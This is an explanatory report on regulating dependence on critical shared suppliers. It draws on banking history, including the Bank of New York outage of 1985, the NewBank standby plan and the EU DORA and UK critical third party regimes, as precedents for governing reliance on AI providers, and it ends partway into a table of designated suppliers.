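# Regulating dependence on critical suppliers: what finance, cloud computing, aviation and nuclear power offer as precedents for AI

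## What concentration risk is and how a shared supplier can fail

Concentration risk is the risk that many organisations, or many functions of one organisation, fail together because they rely on the same supplier. Bank supervisors use the term most, but the risk exists wherever a few companies serve a whole industry. Most airlines fly aircraft from a handful of makers, and a country's nuclear plants may all contain the same component. Regulators in these industries have written rules to address the risk, often after something went wrong. Organisations that rely on a few suppliers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too.

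### Why organisations share suppliers

Rival organisations often end up depending on the same supplier, usually without intending to, because each picks the one that looks best. *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025), guidance from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lists specialised expertise, lower cost, room to grow and better resilience among the motives for using outside suppliers. Cloud computing, which means renting computing power and storage over the internet, offers all of these. A cloud company can spread its data centres over several regions and spend more on security than a mid-sized bank could justify. According to *Third-party dependencies in cloud services* (2019), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, this may make each client considerably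 more resilient, and economies of scale may also lower its costs.

In return, the client gives up some control over the service and can see much less of how it is run. A bank can inspect its own data centre, but if it rents one it has to rely on its contract. The FSB warned that both banks and their regulators may then find it harder to tell whether the service meets legal requirements. The client may also be too small to bargain for better terms. Under the Basel principles, a bank is still responsible to its customers and supervisors for work it outsources.

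### Dependence and market share

A third party is an outside supplier that provides a service or component to a regulated organisation, and regulators call a supplier's own supplier an nth party. A bank might split its work between two software companies to avoid relying on one, but if both run their software on the same cloud, a fault in that cloud can still disrupt both. The Basel Committee counts this shared dependence as concentration. It also distinguishes the risk to a single bank, which that bank must manage, from the risk to the whole banking sector, which supervisors have a role in monitoring.

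Substitutability is how quickly, cheaply and completely a user can replace one supplier with another. A bank that could move to a rival supplier within nine months has a substitute if its present supplier is slowly going bankrupt, but not if the service stops suddenly.

People often measure dependence by market share, because it is the easiest number to get. In 2020, more than 65% of regulated UK financial firms used the same four companies for cloud infrastructure, according to a UK government figure reported in the National Law Review. That may well be a reason to worry, but the figure does not show what the firms ran on those clouds, how fast they could have moved it elsewhere, or whether the biggest banks were among them. Regulators using the FSB's *Enhancing Third-Party Risk Management and Oversight* (2023), a set of tools for banks and their supervisors, need those details to judge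 how critical the service is, how easily users can replace it, and how much the financial system depends on the users themselves. A company that supplies staff-training software to nine banks in ten could go offline for a week without much harm, while a company with a tenth of some other market could stop that market if its few clients process most of the trades.

*Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* (Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Bank of England staff on how disruption spreads through the financial system, describes several real incidents. In November 2023, attackers struck ICBC Financial Services, an important clearing firm in the market for US government bonds. The attack caused some disruption, but traders had several other ways to deal and the damage stayed limited. In July 2024, a fault at Swift, the messaging service that banks use worldwide,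 halted settlement in the UK's high-value payment system for four hours. The payment system had no ready substitute for Swift, but service returned in time for every payment to settle the same day. The harm therefore depends on how long a stoppage lasts as well as how many users it reaches, and market share doesn't measure either the available alternatives or the speed of recovery.

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) lists market share as one indicator among many and puts the cost and time of switching suppliers under a separate heading. Regulators find data on switching much harder to collect than data on market share. The FSB saw little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily AI services could be replaced.

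### Ten banks and one supplier

A simple calculation with ten hypothetical banks shows the effect of sharing a supplier. Each bank relies on a supplier that has a 1% chance of stopping on any given day. In the first case, each bank has its own supplier, and the suppliers fail independently. In the second, all ten banks use the same supplier.

| On a given day | Ten independent suppliers | One shared supplier |
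|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks down | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank is down | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that at least three are down | 0.011% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are down | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

The expected number of stopped banks is ten times 0.01 in both columns, because averages add up the same way whether or not the failures are linked. The chance that all ten stop together is 0.01 to the tenth power with separate suppliers (first column) and 0.01 with a shared supplier (second column). Separate suppliers leave some bank in trouble on about 35 days a year while the others keep running, whereas a shared supplier stops all ten banks on three or four days a year.

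The 10⁻²⁰ figure is too low to be a realistic forecast. It implies a wait of 10²⁰ days, which is millions of times the age of the universe, but real suppliers share power grids, software and attackers, so ten of them will fail together far more often than that. Nuclear engineers have a formula for such partly dependent failures. The comparison still holds in direction, because the average is the same but the worst day is very different.

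That matters only if ten banks stopping at once does more harm than ten banks stopping on ten different days. Economists who study bank failures usually assume that it does. *Contagion and Stability in Financial Networks* (2016) measures the harm from a crisis as the number of failed banks raised to a power *s*, where *s* is at least 1, and averages this over all possible outcomes. *Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems* (2013) gives a reason for setting *s* above 1: as more banks fail, the survivors hoard more cash, and households and firms find it harder to get any. Both papers concern bankruptcy, but the idea also applies to stoppages. A customer whose bank is down can often pay with a card from another bank, unless that bank is down too.

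For the ten banks, the formula with *s* = 1 gives the same expected harm, 0.1, whether they use independent suppliers or a shared one. With *s* = 2, the expected harm is 0.109 with independent suppliers and 1 with a shared one, about nine times as much. To match the independent suppliers, the shared supplier would have to stop on about 0.11% of days instead of 1%. With *s* = 3, it would have to be nearly eighty times as reliable as the suppliers it replaced. These results depend heavily on the exponent, which is a guess.

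A shared supplier is often more reliable, which is much of the reason for using one. *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (Asensio, Bouveret and Harris, 2021), an article for the European Union's securities regulator, presents a model that includes this advantage. In each hour, a working firm has a fixed chance of going down, and a firm that is down has a fixed chance of recovering. Firms that move to the cloud spend less time down on average, but all the clients of one cloud company go down together. The failure rates come from the published records of clearing houses (the institutions that stand between buyers and sellers of securities) and of Google Cloud, and an event counts as systemic when three firms are down together for at least two hours. Such events were roughly a thousand times more likely with the cloud than without it. When every firm also had a backup at a different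 cloud company, the risk fell to about its level without the cloud.

The thousandfold figure is a rough estimate. Asensio and colleagues assumed that firms outside the cloud fail independently, and they acknowledge that this exaggerates the difference. They also assumed that cloud companies fail independently of one another, which makes the backup look more reliable than it is. Their less obvious result about recovery speed may be more useful to a regulator. In the case where only a stoppage of a full trading day would do systemic harm, doubling the hourly chance of recovery brought the risk down to their chosen target, but halving the number of failures did not.

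### Why a single firm does too little

In both columns of the table, each bank's own chance of being down is 1%. A bank that leaves the shared supplier for a separate one of equal quality therefore pays the cost of moving and gains no reliability. Yet with *s* = 2, its departure alone cuts the expected cost to the system from 1 to 0.82. This is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. The same applies to backups. Asensio and colleagues found that firms may benefit from joining the cloud and still have too little reason to pay for a second provider, even where the system would gain if all of them did. They concluded that regulators might have to require one.

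The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) describes a cyber-attack on a technology supplier in the United States that left several banks struggling to send payments through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. Other banks then received less money than they otherwise would have, and had to draw on their reserves or borrow to cover the gap. Those banks could not have prevented this by choosing their own suppliers more carefully.

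Each bank has a small incentive to reduce the shared risk, since every bank suffers in a general crisis and will pay something to avoid one. But banks may also have a reason to stay with the same supplier, because a bank loses customers to its rivals if it alone is down and has a ready excuse if they are all down together. Even a bank that wanted to act would lack the information, because it can read its own contracts but not those of the other nine. The UK Treasury said in a 2022 policy statement, quoted by Out-Law, "No single firm can manage risks originating from a concentration" of critical services in one supplier.

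None of this proves that regulators should break up every concentration. The FSB accepts that a firm may reasonably judge one leading supplier to be safer than several lesser ones, or than doing the work itself. A second supplier also adds costs and complications. The hard question is how much money and everyday reliability to give up for protection against a rare but severe failure. Asensio and colleagues left the cost of backups out of their model, so regulators cannot use it to settle that question.

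### Three kinds of failure and the tools against them

So far "failure" has meant that the service stops. In early 2023, attackers stopped the service of ION, a company that processes derivatives trades in a market with few suppliers, and the Swift fault had the same effect by accident. Users can at least tell when a service stops, and they then need either a quick repair or an alternative.

A supplier can also keep running and deliver the same defect to every user. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed software update that disabled Windows computers around the world. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate systems fail from one shared cause. A spare copy of the product doesn't help, because it contains the same fault. Diversity, the use of differently designed systems for the same job, does help. Defects can also stay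 hidden for years or corrupt records without stopping anything, and restarting the system then doesn't repair the damage. Adeney and colleagues report that when the Bank of England tested firms against a simulated cyber-attack in 2022, it found that corrupted data might make it impossible to complete critical payments on the day they were due.

A user can also lose the right to use a product that still works. A supplier can end a contract or retire a product, and a government can forbid a sale or order equipment out of service. Users of the AI model Claude Fable 5 lost access in this way in June 2026. A backup protects users only if the same decision does not cover it, so a second data centre belonging to the same supplier does not help. One kind of failure can also lead to another. When a defect harms one airline and a regulator grounds that type of aircraft, every airline that flies it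 loses the use of it.

Regulators have six main tools against these failures. They can place duties on the user, such as keeping a register of suppliers, planning for disruption and preparing an exit plan, a tested way to leave a supplier while keeping the service running. They can oversee the supplier directly, usually after designation, a formal decision that the supplier is critical. Defect reporting rules require whoever finds a fault to tell the regulator, who can then warn other users. A recall requires the repair, replacement or withdrawal of every copy of a defective product. Regulators can also require diversity, so that one design fault cannot disable everything at once, and standby capacity, a reserve that takes over when the main service stops. Each tool has limits. The FSB itself doubts that an exit plan will help much in a short, severe outage. Standby capacity can recreate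 the problem of shared dependence because, as Adeney and colleagues point out, several firms may be counting on the same reserve. If ten banks plan separately, for example, each may consider a standby service sufficient even though it has room for only two of them.

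## The Bank of New York failure of 1985 and the plan for a standby bank

US bank examiners have long been able to inspect outside firms that work for banks, under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. Much of the Act deals with "bank service companies", which the U.S. Code's *Bank Service Company Act* defines as companies wholly owned by insured banks. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulation and examination of bank service companies*, the regulator of a regularly examined bank may also regulate and examine any service covered by the Act that the bank has someone else perform, as if the bank were performing it on its own premises.

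The power applies only when a bank, or a company in its group, buys the service, and only to the kinds of service the Act authorises. Examiners can press a supplier to improve weak controls, but they cannot provide a replacement if the supplier stops providing the service. The Act also has no equivalent of designation, which the EU and the UK now use for critical technology suppliers.

The Act mattered little in the market for US government bonds, because the critical supplier, the Bank of New York, was itself a bank and its biggest clients were securities dealers. Regulators already supervised the bank directly, but this did not prevent its computers from failing in November 1985.

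### The software failure of November 1985

The Bank of New York was a clearing bank for US government securities, the bonds and bills the government sells to borrow money. These securities change hands over Fedwire, a system the Federal Reserve (the Fed) runs mainly for banks. Most large securities dealers were not banks, so they relied on clearing banks to hold their securities, settle their trades and lend them money during the day. There were four clearing banks at the time, according to *Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price 2015), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond paper.

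Suppose a dealer buys $10 million of bonds and sells them on the same day. When the bonds reach the clearing bank, Fedwire automatically takes $10 million out of that bank's account at the Fed and pays the seller. The clearing bank then passes the bonds to the next buyer and gets $10 million back. Between the two steps, the bank's account may be overdrawn. The Fed tolerates this "daylight overdraft" because it is normally repaid quickly.

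On Wednesday 20 November the Bank of New York handled a record number of transfers. Its newly installed software had a flaw that made it fail at 32,000 transactions, and the bank reached that limit that day. The failure damaged the database of accounts and transactions, which the bank needed to tell the Fed where each security should go next. Other firms kept delivering securities to the bank, and Fedwire automatically took the payments from the bank's account, while almost no money came back in.

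The Fed was slow to learn of the problem. Early on Thursday the bank reported, in what looked like a routine message, that it was still finishing the previous day's work. The New York Fed heard about a software problem at about 11:30 a.m. but did not learn until the afternoon that the bank could not send securities out. By 2:15 p.m. the overdraft had passed $20 billion, and by 8:30 p.m. it was nearly $30 billion. The New York Fed kept Fedwire open into the early hours so that the bank could deliver what it could and borrow from other lenders. When the system closed at 2:15 a.m., the Fed lent the bank $22.6 billion overnight, about one and a half times the bank's total assets. The bank had also miscalculated its position and ended the night another $1 billion overdrawn.

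Volcker (1985), then the Fed's chair, gave Congress the same $22.6 billion figure three weeks later. The figure also appears in the full title of the hearing record, the House Subcommittee on Domestic Monetary Policy's *The Federal Reserve Bank of New York discount window advance* (1986).

The Fed could stop the overdraft from growing by refusing to accept more securities for the bank's account. It did so for about an hour and a half on Friday, after another $2 billion had built up by 11 a.m. According to Ennis and Price, the president of the New York Fed later testified that the pause left some other firms less willing and able to transfer securities among themselves. The bank fixed its computers later that day and repaid the loan.

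### The loan and the incentive to be careful

Volcker defended the loan by arguing that refusing it would have spread the damage. Other firms would have run short of cash, their banks would have gone into overdraft, and those banks would have asked the Fed for loans instead. The Fed ran little risk of losing money because it held the undelivered government securities and other assets of the bank as collateral.

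The loan's interest rate was harder to defend. At 7.5% a year, or about $4.7 million for the night, it was lower than the rate banks were charging one another. Volcker told Congress that other transactions between the Fed and the bank happened to cancel out this subsidy, and that the bank had also borne the cost of financing some $25 billion of securities overnight without earning interest on them. But he thought a penalty rate might be appropriate in future, to encourage better backup systems. The Federal Reserve's *Policy to deal with exceptionally large borrowings from discount window* (1986), issued that May, covered borrowing caused by computer breakdowns.

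Ennis and Price think the larger problem is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. If dealers expect the Fed to step in, they have less reason to insist on a reliable clearing bank, and the clearing bank has less reason to pay for backup sites and testing. Ennis and Price also doubt that such an outage creates an externality. Because everyone in the clearing system has a contract with someone else in it, they compare a failed settlement to a delivery of parts that doesn't reach a carmaker.

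The small number of clearing banks weakens that comparison. By 2002 there were only two, and when regulators consulted the market that year, respondents agreed that if a clearing bank stopped operating, its clients could not get the service from anyone else in the short run. A dealer can ask for better terms in its contract, but it has little leverage if it can't switch to another bank.

When asked, Volcker said the Fed would be extremely reluctant to clear securities itself. Private banks continued to do it, under closer supervision.

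### Two clearing banks and 11 September 2001

The number of clearing banks fell mainly because of mergers. By the early 1990s only the Bank of New York and the bank that is now JPMorgan Chase remained, according to the Working Group on Government Securities Clearance and Settlement's *Report to the Federal Reserve Board* (2003). The investment magazine IPE reported that the Bank of New York cleared more than half of the market in Treasury bills, the government's short-term debt, from Lower Manhattan.

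The attacks of 11 September 2001 knocked out one of the bank's data centres and many of its telephone and data links. The bank had backups, but the one for its clients' payment connections was at its Wall Street headquarters, close to the World Trade Center. Investment Executive's *Wall Street feels effects of a clearing backlog* explains that this arrangement met the rules because the two sites used different power grids and telephone switching systems. The rules had not allowed for an event that affected the whole district. A Bank of New York executive told Bank Systems & Technology that some trades may have settled without clients knowing, because the clients had lost their connections to the bank. The bank bought 800 mobile phones so that its staff could call them.

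Sellers across the market failed to deliver securities on time. Fleming and Garbade, economists at the New York Fed, found that these failures rose from $1.7 billion a day in the week before the attacks to as much as $190 billion a day afterwards. The Bank of New York's troubles do not explain all of the increase, because other firms also lost records and communications. The failures lasted partly because interest rates were low, so late delivery cost sellers little. The disruption also affected government borrowing, and the US Treasury cancelled an auction of four-week bills, according to GAO, the auditor that works for Congress.

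### Recovery within two hours

Three US regulators of banks and securities markets, the Federal Reserve, OCC and SEC, responded with guidance on how fast critical firms should recover and where they should keep their backups. Their *Interagency Paper on Sound Practices to Strengthen the Resilience* (2003) set different goals for two groups of firms.

| | Core clearing and settlement organisations | Other significant firms |
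|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Market utilities, and private firms without a viable immediate substitute | As a guideline, firms that settle at least 5% of the value in a critical market |
| Recovery goal | Same business day, aiming for two hours | Same business day, aiming for four hours |
| Deadline to comply | End of 2004 | Generally three years |

The goals were targets for planning and testing, since an actual recovery might depend on telephone lines or the time of day. Backup sites were to be far enough away to escape whatever had hit the main site, though the regulators set no minimum distance. They were also to have separate power, water, transport and communications, and had to work even if the main site's staff could not travel. Many firms used synchronous storage, which keeps two sites' records always identical but works only over a limited range. The clearing banks therefore needed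 a more distant site as well. Firms had to test their backups with clients and suppliers.

Respondents to the draft raised two objections that apply well beyond banking. Some warned that strict rules could make the business so expensive that firms would leave, making the market more concentrated. Others pointed out that distant backup sites, including those of outside suppliers, were often close to one another, so a single disaster could disable many firms' backups at once. GAO later found that critical organisations had improved their defences, some by adding distant backup sites, but that some were still vulnerable to a wide-scale disaster.

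A distant backup site is a good defence against a bomb or a power cut, but it would have helped much less in 1985 if it had run the same faulty software and copied the same damaged database. The working group accepted in its 2003 report that geographic distance gives no protection against a cyber-attack, and asked for further study.

### A bank with no staff of its own

Regulators had also asked the working group, which included both clearing banks and their clients, whether each bank could stand in for the other. The group concluded that they could not, so having two suppliers had given the market some diversity but no working substitute for either. The banks' systems were quite different, and the banks and their clients would have had to standardise them and build a shared, continuously updated record of every trade. The surviving bank might also have been unwilling or unable to lend enough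 to the whole market.

The group relied on making each clearing bank more resilient to deal with physical and computer failures. It also proposed NewBank, a dormant bank with a licence and a list of committed owners, ready to take over the accounts of a clearing bank that lost the market's trust through financial or legal trouble, such as an accounting scandal or an indictment. The failed bank's computers and staff would still work, but clients would no longer want to leave their money and securities there.

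The Working Group on NewBank Implementation's *Report to the Federal Reserve Board* (2005) added details to the design. At least 25 firms would own NewBank, each holding less than 5% so that none became subject to the law on bank holding companies. The obvious candidates were dealers who used either clearing bank. While dormant, NewBank would need only about $2.5 million, and the owners would promise to raise its capital to $500 million if it opened.

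1. A clearing bank loses the market's confidence, and no well-qualified bank immediately buys its clearing business.
2. New York's banking superintendent and the Federal Reserve Board authorise NewBank to open, and the owners pay in the capital.
3. The exiting bank hands over a list of its clients, and NewBank asks them to transfer their contracts.
4. The exiting bank's staff and computers continue to process the trades, but NewBank holds the accounts and decides how much to lend to each client.
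5. The exiting bank keeps looking for a buyer. If it has not sold the business within a year, NewBank closes and returns its remaining capital to the owners.

NewBank was originally going to buy part of the exiting bank's equipment. The implementation group dropped this plan because other parts of the exiting bank would still need much of the equipment, and because moving the clearing staff meant renegotiating their employment contracts, which would take too long in a crisis. NewBank's senior executives would come from the firms that owned it, and the managers of its day-to-day processing from the exiting bank.

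NewBank was cheap as standby capacity, but it covered only a narrow range of failures. It would have replaced the clearing bank's finances but kept its operations, so it could not have helped in 1985 or 2001, when the operations failed. The plan also did not cover a clearing bank on the point of collapse, which the groups left to the government's deposit insurer.

Much of a clearing bank's lending supported tri-party repo, in which a dealer borrows cash from an investor, usually overnight, against securities, with the clearing bank as intermediary. Each clearing bank handled at least $800 billion of it. The implementation group tested NewBank against the failure of a dealer with $125 billion of securities, using market prices from 1994 to 2004. The loss would have been about $3.5 billion if every type of security had its worst fall at once, and $1.8 billion in the worst period that actually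 occurred. The dealer's collateral would exceed its borrowing by nearly $5 billion, enough to cover either loss, so NewBank's $500 million of capital was mainly meant to reassure clients.

Cash was a tighter constraint than losses. The group calculated that if NewBank had to borrow from the Fed on standard terms while it sold the failed dealer's securities, it could fall $1.7 billion short, more than three times its capital. The group proposed that NewBank ask weaker dealers for extra collateral, which they might have struggled to find in a crisis. Clients also had to agree to move to NewBank. The money market funds that supplied much of the cash refused any automatic transfer, so each fund's board would have had to approve NewBank at the time of the move. The group hoped that a prepared information pack and a credit rating would speed up approval.

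The Federal Reserve (2005) endorsed the plan that December, and a trade group, The Bond Market Association, agreed to carry it out. The association still had to find owners for the standby bank, draft the service contracts, test changes to both clearing banks' systems and obtain a credit rating. GlobalCapital's *BMA Leads Implementation Of 'NewBank'* reported that the association had set no date for choosing the owners.

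NewBank never opened. Powell (2016), then a Federal Reserve governor, said in the speech *Government securities settlement* that the proposal was "ultimately put aside" but gave no reason. SIFMA, the trade body that succeeded The Bond Market Association, used ideas from the project to restart a type of repo trading between clients of the two clearing banks, which had stopped in 2003. After the 2008 financial crisis, according to a New York Fed chronology, reformers worked to reduce the market's need for daytime loans from clearing banks. NewBank would have shifted the market's dependence on these loans to another lender without reducing it.

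### From two clearing banks to one

In July 2016 JPMorgan announced that it would stop settling government securities for most dealers by the end of 2017. Reuters' *JPMorgan to stop settling government securities for dealers* (2016) noted that this would leave BNY Mellon, formerly the Bank of New York, as the only clearing bank for such trades. JPMorgan called the business a "non-core service", and the decision affected about 30 clients, according to Global Custodian's *JP Morgan closes GCF repo settlement*. BNY Mellon already had more than 80% of the market, mainly because its clients had been merging.

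The authorities did not try to keep JPMorgan in the business or recruit a replacement. Powell described a gradual transition, which regulators could extend if problems arose, and higher standards for BNY Mellon, the bank that remained. It would have to be as resilient as a systemically important market utility and meet the capital and cash requirements that apply to the largest US banks. Those banks must also plan how to keep critical services running if they default, which serves part of the purpose intended for NewBank. Powell said the Fed had no particular market structure in mind and would consider proposals from new entrants, including one from the company that owns the market's clearing house.

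BNY Mellon accepted the higher standards. It set up a separate subsidiary for the business (Fox Business, *BNY Government Securities Unit Formed to Settle Treasury Trades*) and told Bloomberg that it was spending more on backup, capacity and staff (Mutual Fund Directors Forum, *BNY Mellon to Control Majority of Repo Clearing Transactions*, 2017).

One could argue that losing one of the two clearing banks should not make the market much less resilient. The New York Fed's *Conference on Treasury Market Structure, October 24, 2016* reports a panellist's point that even with two clearing banks, no dealer had a "hot backup", meaning one that could take over at once.

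This argument is right about a sudden outage, where better backup sites at BNY Mellon probably do more good than a rival whose systems nobody can switch to in time. But the second bank still mattered for slower failures, and JPMorgan's departure is the best evidence. Its clients had more than a year to leave and another bank to move to. If BNY Mellon ever had to give up the business, its clients might get as much notice, but someone would first have to build a bank for them to move to.

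## Direct oversight of banks' technology suppliers in the EU and the UK

Regulators already supervised the Bank of New York because it was a bank. Most technology suppliers, including Amazon and Microsoft, are not banks, so until recently financial regulators in the EU and the UK dealt with them mainly through their clients. A bank had to include certain terms in its contracts with suppliers and answer to its regulator if a supplier failed to deliver the service. Since 2025, laws in both jurisdictions have also allowed financial regulators to oversee the most important suppliers directly.

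The EU's law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), better known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Its preamble lists several reasons for going beyond rules on banks. Large suppliers sell the same standard service to all kinds of customers, so banks often struggled to negotiate terms that met their own legal duties. Even a bank with a contractual right to inspect its supplier could find it hard to enforce, and many contracts left banks unable to monitor their suppliers' subcontractors. Supervisors had no good way to find out which suppliers the whole sector depended on. European outsourcing guidelines from 2019 and 2021 had not solved this.

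The UK Treasury similarly concluded in a 2022 statement that no single firm can manage the risk of concentration in one supplier. In 2023, Parliament gave the Treasury and the regulators new powers.

### What DORA requires of financial firms

DORA has applied since January 2025 to most of the EU's financial firms, about 22,000 in all, including banks, insurers and clearing houses. It covers information and communications technology (ICT) services, which include almost any digital or data service except traditional telephone lines. The strictest duties apply when a service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose disruption would seriously harm the firm's finances or its services to customers.

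Each firm must keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services and mark those that support critical or important functions. It must report new arrangements to its regulator at least once a year and hand over the full register on request. Regulators can combine the registers to see which suppliers many firms use, something no bank could work out from its own contracts.

Before signing a contract for a critical or important function, a firm must assess its concentration risk. It must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the firm would have several such contracts with the same supplier or with closely connected ones. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using a different supplier. It must also consider long chains of subcontractors and how it would recover its data if the supplier went bankrupt.

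The firm may still sign the contract, because DORA sets no limit on how much a firm can buy from one supplier. The assessment covers the firm's own dependence, so ten banks could each carefully assess the same cloud company and give it one contract, and all ten would stop operating at the same time if it failed.

DORA also gives firms contract terms that they had struggled to negotiate. For critical or important functions, the contract must give the firm and its regulator unrestricted rights to enter the supplier's premises, inspect its systems and audit its work. If this would infringe other clients' rights, the firm and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance. The supplier must test its contingency plans and take part in the firm's security tests, in which specialists imitate a real attack. It must also help the firm during an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand.

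The firm also needs an exit plan that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking its regulator's rules or giving its clients a worse service. The plan must name alternatives, and the firm must test it "sufficiently" and review it periodically. The contract must include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves elsewhere. These requirements help protect the firm if a supplier is getting worse or wants to leave the market, as JPMorgan did in 2016, but they help little if the supplier's systems are down, because the supplier then can't provide the service during the transition.

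### How the EU decides which suppliers are critical

The European Supervisory Authorities for banking (EBA), insurance and pensions (EIOPA), and securities markets (ESMA) decide which suppliers to designate. They must consider how much a large failure at the supplier would harm financial services, how important its clients are, whether those clients rely on it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it.

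The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of 22.2.2024* (2024) divides the assessment into two steps. The first applies numerical thresholds, and a supplier must meet all of them to reach the second. Only services that support critical or important functions count.

| Criterion | Threshold at the first step |
|---|---|
| Effect of a failure | In at least one category of financial firm, such as insurers, the supplier serves 10% of the firms, and its clients hold 10% of the assets |
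| Importance of clients that are banks | One globally important bank, or three banks on the EU's list of other systemically important ones, or one on that list with a score above 3,000 |
| Importance of other clients | One systemic clearing house, trading venue, securities depository or trade repository, or three other systemic firms |
| Substitutability | For 10% of the firms in at least one category, no other supplier has the capacity, or moving would be "highly difficult" |

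The 10% tests can produce odd results. Suppose a market has 200 insurers. A supplier that serves 50 small ones with 5% of the assets fails the test for assets, which seems reasonable. But a supplier that serves the 15 largest, with 60% of the assets, fails the test for numbers, because 15 is only 7.5% of the firms. It could still qualify through another category of client, and some categories are small. If there were only ten clearing houses, for example, serving one would meet the test for numbers.

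In the second step, the authorities judge how severely a stoppage would affect clients, how far the important clients depend on one another, and whether real alternatives exist. They also consider whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors as other suppliers. They can designate subcontractors too.

Many companies that responded to the consultations thought 10% was too low and would bring in too many suppliers. Some proposed starting with higher thresholds and lowering them later. The European Commission kept the 10% figure. Respondents also suggested defining a difficult migration, for example as one that takes more than 12 months and costs at least 5% of a firm's IT budget. The final act has no such definition, so the authorities decide what "highly difficult" means.

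A supplier has six weeks to respond before the authorities make a final decision on whether to designate it. A supplier can also apply to be designated, and the authorities must answer within six months. Some suppliers are exempt, including financial firms that sell ICT services to other financial firms, and companies that supply only their own group. A designated supplier based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or EU financial firms may no longer use it.

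### The lead overseer and its powers

The lead overseer of each designated supplier is whichever of the three authorities is responsible for the clients with the most assets. It draws up a yearly plan and works with a team that includes staff from national regulators. It can demand documents, summon the supplier's representatives and inspect the supplier's premises. It examines security, backup plans and testing, and how easily clients could take their data and software elsewhere.

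The overseer can then recommend changes, for instance to how the supplier distributes software updates, to contract terms that could create a single point of failure, or to its use of subcontractors. A recommendation can eventually lead to an order, but the order goes to the banks:

1. Within three months of finishing an investigation or inspection, the overseer sends its recommendations to the supplier.
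2. The supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. If it doesn't reply, or its explanation is inadequate, the overseer names it publicly, unless publication would do disproportionate damage.
3. National regulators tell the supplier's clients about the risks, and the clients must take them into account.
4. If a client does too little about a risk, its regulator warns that it may issue an order within 60 days.
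5. As a last resort, the regulator orders the client to suspend some or all use of the service until the supplier has dealt with the risk. It can also order the client to end the contract.

Under DORA, the overseer must impose a daily penalty on a supplier that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on what it has done about the recommendations, if it still has not complied after at least 30 days. The penalty does not apply to a supplier that simply rejects a recommendation. The maximum is 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €1 million a day, which over six months comes to about €180 million, or 0.5% of its annual turnover.

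The power to suspend a service is much stronger, but regulators may find it hardest to use against the suppliers that matter most. They designate a supplier partly because its clients can't easily replace it, so ordering clients to stop using it could cause the disruption that regulators want to prevent. DORA therefore requires a regulator to consider whether a suspension would endanger the client's business before ordering one, and to give the client time to carry out its exit plan. The threat is more credible against a single risky service that banks could do without for a while than against a cloud company's basic storage and computing.

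Many of the largest suppliers are American. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority does not object. Otherwise it must rely on evidence from the EU subsidiary and other sources. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over cloud companies, even though some of their EU subsidiaries are on the list.

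### The UK's critical third parties regime

The UK regime comes from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 and has no numerical thresholds. According to the FCA's *Critical third parties*, the Treasury may designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much essential financial activities depend on the services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them.

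The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees the designated suppliers together with the Bank of England and the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers. The three regulators can recommend suppliers for designation, but the Treasury decides after consulting them and the supplier. A minister is therefore involved in each designation, unlike in the EU.

The regulators published their rules in November 2024, and the rules took effect on 1 January 2025, although they bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it. Under six general "fundamental rules", a designated supplier must act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, act prudently, manage its risks effectively, and organise its affairs responsibly. It must also be open and cooperative with the regulators and tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know. UK banks have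 long had to follow similar rules.

More specific requirements cover matters such as cyber security, the supplier's own suppliers, changes to its systems and the orderly ending of a service. For each important service, the supplier must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption and test whether it could stay within that level in severe but plausible scenarios. It must also keep an incident management plan and rehearse it with a sample of its clients.

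In the UK, after a serious incident, the supplier sends the regulators and the affected clients an initial report, then updates, and finally an account of the causes and lessons. Such reports could have helped in 1985, when the Fed was slow to learn of the Bank of New York's trouble. In the EU, the duty to report major incidents to regulators falls mainly on financial firms, although the lead overseer checks whether a supplier promptly informs its clients.

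If a supplier breaks the UK rules, the regulators can direct it to act, criticise it publicly, or restrict or forbid its services to financial firms, but they can't fine it. As in the EU, the most severe sanction would also hurt the supplier's clients.

The regulators received 62 responses to their consultation on these rules, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Suppliers tended to want lower compliance costs, while financial firms wanted suppliers to be more accountable and share more information. The financial firms had good reason to welcome the regime, since regulators can make demands of a large cloud company that a mid-sized insurer cannot.

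### The designated companies

The EU authorities published their first list of critical suppliers, which has 19 names, on 18 November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they started with the firms' registers of contracts and assessed the suppliers with national regulators. Suppliers could then respond before the authorities made their final decisions. Dudkowiak's *ESAs Publish First List of Critical ICT Providers Under DORA*, a law firm's note, names all 19.

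The UK Treasury made its first four designations, all of cloud companies, in July 2026, and they took effect on 13 July. Five more suppliers followed on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The table groups the companies by their main business with financial firms.

| Type of supplier | EU list | UK list |
|---|---|---|
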